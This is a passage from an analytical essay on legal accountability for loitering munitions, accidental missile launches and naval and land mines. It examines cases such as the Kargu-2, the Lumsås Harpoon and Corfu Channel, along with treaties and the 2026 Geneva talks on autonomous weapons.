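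The study is better evidence that human control is uncertain than that it has declined, because brochures don't show how long operators look at the screen before approving a strike. Much of the available information also comes from manufacturers, who have reasons to stress human control to critics and autonomy to customers. The chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, has spoken openly about autonomy, saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

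This uncertainty weakens accountability. If a munition kills a farmer and the army says an operator approved the strike, an outsider usually cannot check. A recording of the video, the operator's commands and the munition's mode would help a lot, if the army kept it and let someone see it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over such a claim concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with rotors. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting a year earlier, when the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It added that these systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to their operators.

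The panel did not establish that a machine had killed people autonomously, although many news reports treated this as the first such case. It named no one killed by a Kargu-2 and described no occasion on which one had demonstrably selected its own target. It also did not identify who launched the munitions or with what settings. Its remark about programming concerns what the weapon could do, and its statement that the attackers engaged the convoys "remotely" would fit an operator at a screen.

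The manufacturer, STM, responded that an operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions. But Bode and Watts found that before the panel's report, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning for processing images. These statements could both be true if the weapon had an autonomous mode and the forces in Libya left it off. The forces may instead have switched it on without STM knowing or wanting to say so.

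Even if a Kargu-2 did choose its own targets, the attack was not necessarily unlawful. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets, unlike soldiers who are surrendering or are too badly wounded to fight. People are a much worse target class than radars because a person can become protected in seconds, by dropping a rifle and raising both hands, and the munition's software would have to detect the change. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations. A commander could reduce the danger to civilians by limiting the search to a road that only enemy convoys were using, but that would not protect wounded soldiers in the trucks.

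To assign responsibility in Libya, an investigator would need to know who launched each munition, in which mode, over what area and with what description of a target. Without these facts, whether a machine made the decision hardly matters, because no one could hold the operator of a manually guided drone to account on this evidence either.

### The Orbiter 1K in Nagorno-Karabakh

Investigators at least knew whom to question in a case involving the Orbiter 1K, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company Aeronautics. In August 2017 Israeli newspapers reported on a complaint to the country's defence ministry. According to the complaint, a company team had gone to Azerbaijan to complete a sale, and their hosts asked them to demonstrate the weapon on an Armenian position with soldiers in it. The complaint alleged that the two operators refused, and that more senior employees then flew the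 munition themselves and narrowly missed. Armenia said that two of its soldiers were lightly wounded. The company denied ever carrying out a demonstration against live targets.

The ministry suspended the company's permission to export the weapon to that customer. Prosecutors announced in 2018 that they were considering charges, and in 2021 they charged the company and several employees under Israel's defence export law. A gag order covered much of the investigation, and no verdict seems to have been published.

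Export law has practical advantages in dealing with an alleged attack on soldiers. A prosecutor can show that a company went beyond its licence without proving who steered the munition in its last seconds, or what that person intended. The licence also sets limits in advance on what the company may supply and to whom. But a conviction for breaking export rules would barely address what happened to the wounded men.

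If the complaint is accurate, the two operators could refuse because they knew what the target was. A crew that launches a Harpy to search an area does not know whether anyone will be near the radar it finds. The crew can object to the size of the area or the length of the search, but refusing an order on those grounds takes more imagination.

### The weapons review and the sensor-fuzed exemption

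Governments can also set limits long before a crew receives an order. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In this review, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects.

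For a loitering munition, the last of these depends heavily on how an army plans to use it. The lawyers reviewing it might accept a two-hour search for air-defence radars in a desert but reject the same search over a port. They can then approve the weapon on condition that crews keep it away from ports. This makes it easier to assign blame later. A commander who ignores the condition is at fault, whereas if the munition fails within its approved limits, attention shifts to the test data and the people who relied on them.

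The procedure has weaknesses. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. Article 36 does not bind Israel, which produces the Harpy, or Turkey, which produces the Kargu-2, because neither is a party to the protocol. The United States is not a party either, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

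The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 leaves much less to judgement. It bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but it exempts some sensor-fuzed weapons, whose submunitions look for a target as they fall. To qualify, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
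- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two submunitions, meets the conditions. The American CBU-105 carries 40, which is too many to qualify however good its sensors are. The United States has not joined the convention. The Saudi-led coalition used the CBU-105 in Yemen, where Human Rights Watch found submunitions that had neither hit a target nor destroyed themselves, although they were designed to self-destruct.

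The convention's drafters worried mainly about wide-area effects and unexploded remnants. Their conditions limit how many objects one weapon can attack and how long its submunitions stay dangerous, but none requires a submunition to recognise the right object. A submunition that singled out and destroyed a school bus would satisfy all five conditions. Still, an inspector can count and weigh the submunitions, and a government that fields a shell with twelve cannot claim to meet the requirement of fewer than ten.

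### The draft rules from Geneva

In Geneva, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has tried to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons in general. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 states have joined. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft as of December that year, would prohibit using such a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It would also have states restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".

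The December draft also says that a weapon, once released, should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human. This would rule out, for example, a munition that learned during the flight to treat pickup trucks as tanks. States should be able to deactivate the weapon in time or should build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. The draft also says that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and it calls for a responsible human chain of command and internal investigations of incidents that may have broken the law.

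These limits would cover most of the problems with the Harpy, but the draft contains no numbers. A state that lets a munition search for nine hours has technically limited the duration. That limit is strict enough if the people responsible can "adequately" anticipate the effects, and the state itself would be the first to judge whether they can.

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a final report by consensus. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report covers any combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the designer's purpose is irrelevant: "What matters is what a system is capable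 of doing." A Kargu-2 with a working autonomous mode would therefore seem to fall under the rules even if its operators never switched that mode on.

The chair also clarified that people have determined the targets if the personnel behind an attack picked out a particular formation. A system can still be an autonomous weapon if they specified only a class of target and the system decides which members of that class to attack. The American directive makes much the same distinction, and the Harpy counts as autonomous under both.

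Under the broad definition, according to EJIL: Talk!, a sensor or analysis software might become part of a weapon system merely because it can feed data into one, and might then need an Article 36 review. If a network combines different sensors on different days, reviewers might not know in advance which combination to review.

The ICRC complained in August that the draft report no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It asked for that limit to return, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The final negotiations disappointed the stricter states. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria regretted that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. Turkey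 had joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### The review conference of November 2026

The conference that met in Geneva from 16 November had to decide what to do with this text. Automated Decision Research had already counted more than 70 states that considered it a good enough basis for negotiations (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries wanted to begin at once, and asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

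Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much open. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine international law, and predicted that another round of discussions without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

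Russia and the United States led the opposition. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that international law already fully applies to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a Swiss news report that the United States was among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia. Under the convention's consensus rule, either country could have blocked the mandate alone.

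The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, welcomed the mandate to start drafting an instrument as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because experts will now draft rules that may not be binding.

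The opponents are right that existing law already requires limits. A commander who sent a Harpy to search a crowded coast for nine hours without checking what was there would violate Article 57. But the article sets no maximum search time, and two careful governments could reach very different answers. Making the December wording binding would not by itself change this. The drafters would have to agree on a limit as easy to check as "fewer than ten", perhaps a maximum search time over populated areas, and their text so far has none.

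## Launch accidents and who was punished

Limits on area, time and target are designed for deliberate launches. In September 1982 a Danish frigate accidentally launched a live Harpoon missile. In July 2016 the crew of a Taiwanese corvette also launched a missile by accident, and it killed a fisherman. In other accidents a crew fired deliberately during an exercise, but the missile homed in on the wrong ship. Nobody intended harm in any of these cases, so the inquiries were mostly about negligence.

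Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Someone alleging negligence normally has to show that the person had a duty to be careful, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the harm. If a technician skips a check but the missile would have gone off anyway, the technician may deserve a reprimand but did not cause the accident.

How much care is reasonable depends on the risk. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, wrote that a person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

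$$B < PL$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ the loss if the accident happens. For a live missile $L$ is very large, so a tedious check is worthwhile even when $P$ is tiny. But we can only expect people to act on the $P$ they could have known. If the manual says that an accident is impossible and a technician believes it, the technician will take $P$ to be zero.

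Many people can be careless before a missile leaves its launcher, including the engineers who designed the safeguards, the company that wrote the manual, the officers who scheduled the test, the supervisor, the operator and, in an exercise, whoever has to keep other ships away.

### The Harpoon from the Peder Skram

On 6 September 1982 the frigate Peder Skram was sailing through the Kattegat, the sea north of Zealand, to join a NATO exercise. Balsved writes in *Missile Incident at Lumsaas* that Commander Henning Olsen of the Naval Materiel Command was finishing a functional test of the ship's Harpoon system after replacing several parts. He was the Danish navy's leading expert on the system and had tested it hundreds of times. According to the manual, no missile could launch unless someone turned a special key in the control panel, and the key was in the captain's safe. Olsen later admitted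 that he might have ignored some blinking lights that should have made him stop.

Just before noon one of the missiles took off. It flew 34 kilometres, passing several merchant ships and a fully loaded car ferry, cut several power lines and hit some trees among the holiday cottages at Lumsås. The warhead exploded about five metres above the ground, destroying four cottages and damaging about 130 others. A retired couple a hundred metres away escaped unhurt. The missile had not yet begun to search for a target with its radar, and might have found the ferry if it had started earlier.

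The navy's lawyer told Olsen the next day that the cause was a technical failure for which he was not responsible. A week later the admiral in charge of the Materiel Command said it was human error, and the defence minister soon said the same in public. In a debate recorded in Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 14* (1984), the opposition politician Pelle Voigt said the explanation had changed because representatives of the US Navy and of McDonnell Douglas, which made the Harpoon, had come to Denmark in the meantime, afraid that a technical fault would spoil a sale to Greece. This was a political opponent's accusation, and the minister declined to discuss the case while it was before a court.

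A court of inquiry reported in October 1983 that Olsen had departed from the manual, tested the system superficially and reacted irresponsibly to the indications on his panel. It blamed nobody else. In *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om fjernelse af ukontrollable missiler* (1984), the left-wing members of parliament Albrechtsen and Holmsgård pointed out that the inquiry had denied any construction fault but conceded a "design weakness".

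An earlier launch of this kind happened on 14 July 1981. Time reported that technicians on the American destroyer Coontz were checking its missiles in the Caribbean when a Harpoon took off towards St. Croix and vanished. The US Navy called this human error too. Shortly afterwards, according to Balsved, McDonnell Douglas told the US Navy that missiles might launch by accident if crews did not follow the manual precisely. The Danish navy did not know about the incident and kept its procedures unchanged.

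Balsved says the inquiry did not take the Coontz accident into account, whereas Albrechtsen and Holmsgård say its report mentioned the accident. Both may be right. If the judges accepted the American explanation, they could have mentioned the Coontz as another case of careless operators without drawing any conclusion about the missile.

By Hand's formula, the failure to warn Denmark looks worse than anything Olsen did, because a warning would have required little more than a letter. One member of parliament argued that the alarm was exaggerated, since two accidental launches among so many tests was a rate of less than one in a thousand. But a small risk per test adds up. If the chance was one in 5,000, someone who ran 500 tests had about a 10 percent chance of accidentally launching a missile, and several navies were testing Harpoons.

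The best evidence in Olsen's favour came from West Germany. According to a Danish newspaper that Albrechtsen and Holmsgård cite, the German navy ran the same test by the rules eight times, with the missiles disconnected, and each time a connected missile would have launched. If so, Olsen's departures from the manual may not have caused the accident. But Olsen had run hundreds of earlier tests without a launch, so the result can't hold for every Harpoon system, and the Germans presumably reproduced some additional condition. In March 1984 the defence minister told parliament that the Peder Skram's system had had a defective fuse and a defective circuit board at the time of the accident. Those defects might have been the additional condition, although Voigt disputed this as well. It is also possible that the blinking lights would have given Olsen time to stop.

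By the time of the debate, his trial in Copenhagen was still pending because he had had another heart attack. A member of parliament who opposed Voigt's side nonetheless complained that the authorities had begun with a military prosecution, then talked of a lower penalty, and finally of a fine.

A second court of inquiry reported that July. Balsved writes in one place that it again found Olsen guilty and in another that it reduced the charges "to almost nothing". Both can be true if the court still thought him at fault but considered the fault minor. Some later accounts say that he was convicted of negligence. The second inquiry also found no basis for prosecuting anyone else, because the time limit in the military penal code had run out.

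The Danish government agreed to compensate the cottage owners and then took legal action against McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis. The company settled for the same amount as the compensation. The settlement casts some doubt on the claim that Olsen alone was responsible, though it doesn't prove that the Harpoon was defective, since a company may settle just to avoid a trial.

### The Hsiung Feng III from Kaohsiung

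In Taiwan, it was clear from the start that people had made mistakes. On the morning of 1 July 2016, the crew of a corvette in harbour at Kaohsiung were rehearsing a simulated launch of the Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. The ship carried four of these missiles, but only two had the training sets that made a simulation safe. The crew had to plug in a connector to pass a launch order to a missile.

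According to the court's findings, as reported in the Taipei Times, Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu asked for four connectors when he needed two. Lieutenant Hsu Po-wei, who was in charge of the ship's weapons, gave him all four. Chen had his subordinates attach them, overlooked that the control system was in combat mode, and left the room for five to seven minutes. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun, now alone, went through the launch procedure and pressed the button. The Maritime Executive's *Three Officers Indicted for Deadly Missile Accident* (2016) adds that he ordered two missiles to fire and that the training safeguards stopped one.

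The other missile flew about 75 kilometres in roughly two minutes. It then searched for a target by itself, found a fishing boat and tore through it without exploding. It killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured his son and two migrant workers. The seeker had apparently worked as designed by finding a ship near the end of the flight, but nobody had chosen this boat as a target.

In August the defence ministry published its own inquiry, which the reporter Chen Wei-han summarised in *MND explains cause of missile incident*. The orders for the drill were ambiguous, and the petty officer wrongly concluded that he should prepare all four missiles. The drill should not have been scheduled, because the rules barred such exercises during a captain's first three months in command and this captain was ten days short of that. The ship was also due to leave on patrol immediately afterwards.

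The navy disciplined people at nearly every level, from the ship's captain to the navy's top commander. Prosecutors charged only the three men closest to the launch, and in 2017 a court in Kaohsiung convicted all three of causing death by negligence:

| Person | Rank | Part in the accident | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu Po-wei | Lieutenant junior grade | Handed over four connectors | 14 months |
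| Chen Ming-hsiu | Chief petty officer | Had all four attached, missed the combat mode, left the room | 2 years |
| Kao Chia-chun | Petty officer second class | Pressed the launch button | 18 months |

Hsu, who had the highest rank, got the shortest sentence, and Chen got a longer one than Kao, who pressed the button. The judge said that Chen's negligence was more serious than Kao's and that Chen refused to admit any wrongdoing, whereas Kao had confessed. Hsu had also denied wrongdoing, so the court must have considered his part in the accident much smaller. The court put more of the blame on Chen than the ministry had. The ministry had said that Kao connected too many missiles by accident, but the court found that Chen had ordered it.

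In June 2018 an appeal court upheld two of the sentences and reduced the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018). The captain's family received more than NT$30 million (about US$1 million at the time) from the state and reached a settlement with the ministry. Unlike Denmark, Taiwan had no foreign manufacturer to recover the money from, because a state-run institute had developed the missile.

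### The Jag Vivek and the Konarak

A deliberate launch at a legitimate practice target can also kill someone by accident. On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the American carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive warhead at a target ship off the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile homed in on the Indian freighter Jag Vivek instead, hit its superstructure near the radio room and killed a crewman. The pilot had launched it from too far away to see either ship.

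The Navy at first blamed the freighter. Navy spokesmen said the ship had been in restricted waters and had "diverted" the missile from its target (Los Angeles Times, *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*). The Navy had issued a notice four days earlier that it would be using the range, and it also broadcast radio warnings. The freighter's captain, P. M. Mirchandani, told reporters that he had been steering a course the Navy gave him. He said the missile range had told him forty minutes before the impact that he was clear of the area. Navy officials could not confirm this (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

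Both accounts could be true if someone at the range misjudged the ship's position and cleared it too early. At 15 knots, a typical speed for a freighter, the ship would have covered about 18 kilometres in those forty minutes. The Harpoon had a nominal range of about 105 kilometres, so a ship that had only just left the danger area could still have been within reach, depending on where the aircraft was and which way it fired.

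The Navy's own explanation is also a reason to look at the people who launched the missile. The Navy said that the missile had been fired "close enough to the path of the merchant vessel" to guide on it. A freighter does nothing to divert a missile except reflect radar waves, as every ship does. The people who planned the shot were responsible for keeping the freighter out of the seeker's view, and a Navy spokesman said that it was standard practice to search the area thoroughly before firing. The captain may also have been careless if he ignored a warning, but later accounts often say that he had left port before the notice reached him. If so, it's hard to see what he did wrong.

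The Navy promised a full investigation, but no final finding or name of anyone punished seems to have become public. The State Department called the Indian embassy to apologise. The first newspaper reports don't mention any payment to the crewman's family.

During an Iranian exercise in the Gulf of Oman on 10 May 2020, the frigate Jamaran fired a Noor anti-ship missile at a training target that the support ship Konarak had released (Dahlgren, 2020, *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident*). The missile hit the Konarak, killing 19 sailors and injuring 15. The accident was attributed to the Konarak staying too close to the target.

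This explains how the missile could find the Konarak, but not why the Jamaran fired while the Konarak was still near the target. The Jamaran's crew had much more reason than the American pilot to expect a ship there, since the Konarak had put the target in place. They could have radioed the Konarak to ask how far away it was, and waited. The Konarak's crew may also have made a mistake, perhaps by misunderstanding when the Jamaran would fire. But a bystander's mistake does not remove the duty of the people firing, because only they can postpone the launch. Iran does not seem to have announced any punishment for the accident or any payment to the families.

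### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Such accidents can still happen when the launching side stays involved until the end. Late on 21 December 2024 (UTC), the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The SM-2 depends on a radar beam from the ship in its last seconds of flight, so the cruiser's crew had more control over their missiles than the Danes or Taiwanese had over theirs. That control did not save the first jet, because the crew believed they were shooting at an enemy anti-ship missile.

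The Marine Corps Times account of the Navy's investigation describes many failures before the launch. Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had done little about it. The cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier Harry S. Truman had spent almost 60 percent of their time at sea apart, and a strike group official complained that they had trained together for only two days. That night, people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and their systems labelled the returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

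The first missile hit a Super Hornet, whose two crew members had ejected just in time. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet and exploded in the water. Someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes after the first report the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off. A faster order might have prevented the near miss, but whoever gave it would first have had to accept that the ship was attacking its own side.

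The investigation found that the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. When it published the investigation that December, it blacked out the other measures against individuals. Officials said the shootdown and the deployment's three other mishaps were all preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

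Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. Officers that senior rarely admit this in writing. The published version does not show whether he faced any consequences. The Navy bore the cost of the lost jet. Some of the airmen, upset by what they saw as a lack of accountability, shared their accounts privately, and someone else posted them online.

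### Blame and the nearest operator

Olsen's case seems to be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and the people behind it. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

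The term is easy to overuse, because an operator is nearly always involved and has nearly always made some mistake. Justifying it requires showing that the operator had little control over the outcome and that people with more control faced lighter consequences. To assess control, accident investigators sometimes ask whether another trained person in the same position would probably have done the same.

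Olsen's case meets both criteria fairly well. If the German tests were right, another expert could have followed the manual and still launched the missile. Two inquiries blamed him alone, while the company that knew about the Coontz received no official blame. A Social Democrat told the Danish parliament that it had become hard to find anyone with technical knowledge who thought Olsen guilty. The fit isn't perfect, since he admitted that he might have ignored some of the lights. McDonnell Douglas also ended up paying, so its reputation was protected more than its money.

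Kao's case fits Elish's idea less well. Another petty officer might have noticed the combat mode, and the court gave a longer sentence to the supervisor who had left him alone. Still, prosecutors charged no one above a junior lieutenant, although more senior officers had approved a drill that broke the navy's own rules. Elish's idea might explain this, but so might the ordinary requirement to prove causation. A prosecutor can easily show that pressing the button killed the fisherman, but it is much harder to show that he would have lived if the drill had taken place ten days later under the same captain.

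Elish's worry still applies under that explanation. If criminal courts need a clear causal link, they will tend to hold the people nearest the launch responsible, even when nobody is trying to protect an admiral or a manufacturer. An organisation could then reduce its own legal risk by keeping a junior person at the console, whether or not that person can prevent much. Disciplinary action can partly correct for this because it does not require proof that a particular failing caused the death. Taiwan used it this way to punish the officers who approved the drill.

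The Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain, who by naval tradition answers for everything his ship does. He had far more authority than an ordinary operator, but he was working with identification equipment that others had failed to get repaired. Because of the blacked-out passages, nobody outside the Navy can tell whether he took the blame for those other people. The term does not fit the Jag Vivek or the Konarak, because officials blamed people on the ships that were hit, who were not operating the missiles.

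The Danish and Taiwanese navies' responses suggest that neither thought its people were the whole problem. Denmark removed the ignition cables from its Harpoons on the day of the accident. By the end of 1982 it had fitted a locked belt over each socket so that nobody could reconnect a cable by mistake, and it later revised the manuals. Taiwan's navy said it would redesign its missile system to prevent accidental launches. Such changes would make sense even if the operators had been entirely at fault, since a good safeguard should also stop careless people. But while Olsen was still awaiting judgment, the Danish defence minister told parliament that safety "in the broadest sense" had not been good enough.

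## Mines and the duties that last after they are laid

The Danish Harpoon did all its damage within minutes of launch, but a mine can kill someone decades after the sailor who laid it has left the navy. The side that uses mines must take precautions beforehand, as with any attack, but it also has duties for as long as the mines stay dangerous. It must record where they are, warn people about them, limit how long they remain active, and eventually remove them.

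The reason is that, as with a loitering munition, the risk to bystanders grows with time, and a mine may wait for months or years. Suppose that civilian vessels come within reach of a mine at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day. The chance that at least one has done so after $t$ days is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a vessel comes that close once every 200 days on average, the chance is about 14 percent after a month, 45 percent after four months and 84 percent after a year. A perfect check of the traffic on the day of laying would hardly change the one-year figure. A warning lowers $\lambda$ because ships stay away, while a timer or a minesweeper limits $t$. Both warning and removal depend on a record of where the mines are.

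A navy can broadcast a notice or send a minesweeper weeks after laying a mine, whereas the crew of an early Harpoon could do nothing about the missile after launch. This ability to act later is probably the best justification for a continuing duty. The duty falls mostly on the state or armed group, since the person who laid the mine may be dead or retired when someone has to clear it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, so the rules for them come from treaties and court judgments.

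### The Hague Convention of 1907

Navies had used mines since the mid-19th century. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*, their extensive use in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 made an international agreement seem desirable. Mines from that war drifted along the coast of neutral China. The Chinese delegate told the 1907 Hague peace conference that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of his countrymen. The conference adopted a convention on contact mines, the eighth of that year's Hague Conventions. The State Department has published the full text.

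Article I limits the active life of some mines. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. In a two-knot current, it could drift 3.7 kilometres in that time. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless when it has missed. A navy has to build these limits into the weapon before using it. But Article I sets no fixed time limit for an anchored mine that stays on its mooring.

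Article II prohibits laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". A navy can therefore defend mining a commercial port by claiming that it also hoped to sink warships. France and Germany made reservations against even this rule.

Article III contains the main continuing duties. States at war must take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. Once they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit". Much of a minefield's value lies in the enemy not knowing where it is, so a navy could use this phrase to delay the announcement for most of a war. Neutral states cannot delay in this way, because Article IV requires them to announce in advance where they are laying mines.

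Article V requires each state to do its utmost to remove its own mines when the war ends. If it laid anchored mines off an enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are, and the enemy then clears its own waters. The convention doesn't explicitly require a state to keep records, but a state without them could not meet this obligation.

The remaining articles weaken the convention considerably. States whose mines did not meet the new standards had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Under Article VII, the convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party. Russia never signed, so the convention did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. China acceded only in 1917, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*. The parties had promised to reopen the question six months before the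 convention's first seven years ended, but that date fell in July 1916, when most of the major naval powers were laying mines.

*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since its adoption. The convention also covers only contact mines, which excludes magnetic and acoustic mines and presumably the CAPTOR. But the article finds that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice even without a treaty, and this influence has mattered in court.

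### Amended Protocol II and the arithmetic of self-destruction

The rules for land mines are more detailed, and they belong to the same convention under which diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. A U.S. Senate report lists amendments the American government wanted to the convention's original mines protocol, including coverage of civil wars and a requirement that remotely delivered mines self-destruct. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, covers civil wars and sets much stricter rules on self-destruction. It does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea.

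Article 3 makes each party to a conflict "responsible for all mines, booby-traps, and other devices employed by it", and the same sentence requires the party to clear, remove, destroy or maintain them. The protocol sets up no procedure for compensation, so this responsibility is better understood as a duty to deal with the mines than as a promise to pay for the harm they do. Others can ask a government to deal with a mine its soldiers laid without first finding out which soldier laid it.

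The record must give the minefield's position relative to at least two reference points, along with the type and number of mines, their fuses, their expected life and when soldiers laid them. Commanders must keep copies high enough in the chain of command for the records to survive the fighting. Newly produced mines must carry the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. When active hostilities end, each side must share its records of mines in areas it no longer controls, although it may withhold them while enemy troops remain on its territory.

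Soldiers must give effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". They must also consider how the minefield will affect local people for as long as it exists when deciding what other precautions are feasible. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must either fence, mark and guard the area and clear it before leaving, or use mines that switch themselves off.

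Anti-personnel mines that arrive by aircraft or artillery must always meet the second standard. No more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. For 10,000 mines, this gives:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.10 = 1{,}000 \qquad 10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, a back-up feature, such as a battery that runs down, has to disable at least 990 of them. The disabled mines remain in the ground with their explosive. A deminer cannot easily tell them from any that still work, so the clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live.

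The limits allow most of the danger to fall in the first few months. In the worst case, 10,000 mines remain active for 30 days and 1,000 of them for another 90, for a total of 390,000 mine-days. The ten mines that may still be active after that would take more than a century to add as many. This timing helps civilians if the army that scattered the mines is still nearby and warns them, but it does little for people who flee across the area in the first week.

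The percentages are also design and manufacturing standards, and a mine that passed its tests may do worse after landing in mud. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no percentages and requires self-destruction or neutralisation only "to the extent feasible".

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 goes further and bans anti-personnel mines completely. Its preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, refers to mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week". Parties still have duties for mines already in the ground.

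| Duty | Hague VIII (contact mines at sea) | Amended Protocol II (land mines) | Ottawa Convention (anti-personnel mines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Only implied | Position, type, number, date and expected life | Report known and suspected mined areas to the UN |
| Warn | When military needs permit | In advance, unless circumstances do not permit | Mark, monitor and fence mined areas until clearance |
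| Limit active life | One hour if unanchored; no fixed limit if anchored | 30 and 120 days for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines | Total ban on use |
| Remove | After the war | Without delay after active hostilities | Within ten years, with possible extensions |

### The Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, in peacetime, four British warships sailed through the Corfu Channel, between the Greek island of Corfu and Albania. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the destroyer Volage struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 44 people and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 recently laid mines in the channel, which the navy had earlier swept and declared safe.

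In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the International Court of Justice ruled on Britain's suit against Albania. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, had let Yugoslavia lay them, or at least had known about them. It offered almost no evidence for the first claim, and Albania had no navy. For the second, it relied on a former Yugoslav officer who had seen sailors load mines onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions. The judges found this insufficient proof for such a grave charge, and they never established who had laid the mines.

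Albania lost on the third claim. The court held that controlling a stretch of water neither proves that a state knows what happens there nor shifts the burden of proof to it. But a state with exclusive control also controls most of the evidence, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided they left no room for reasonable doubt.

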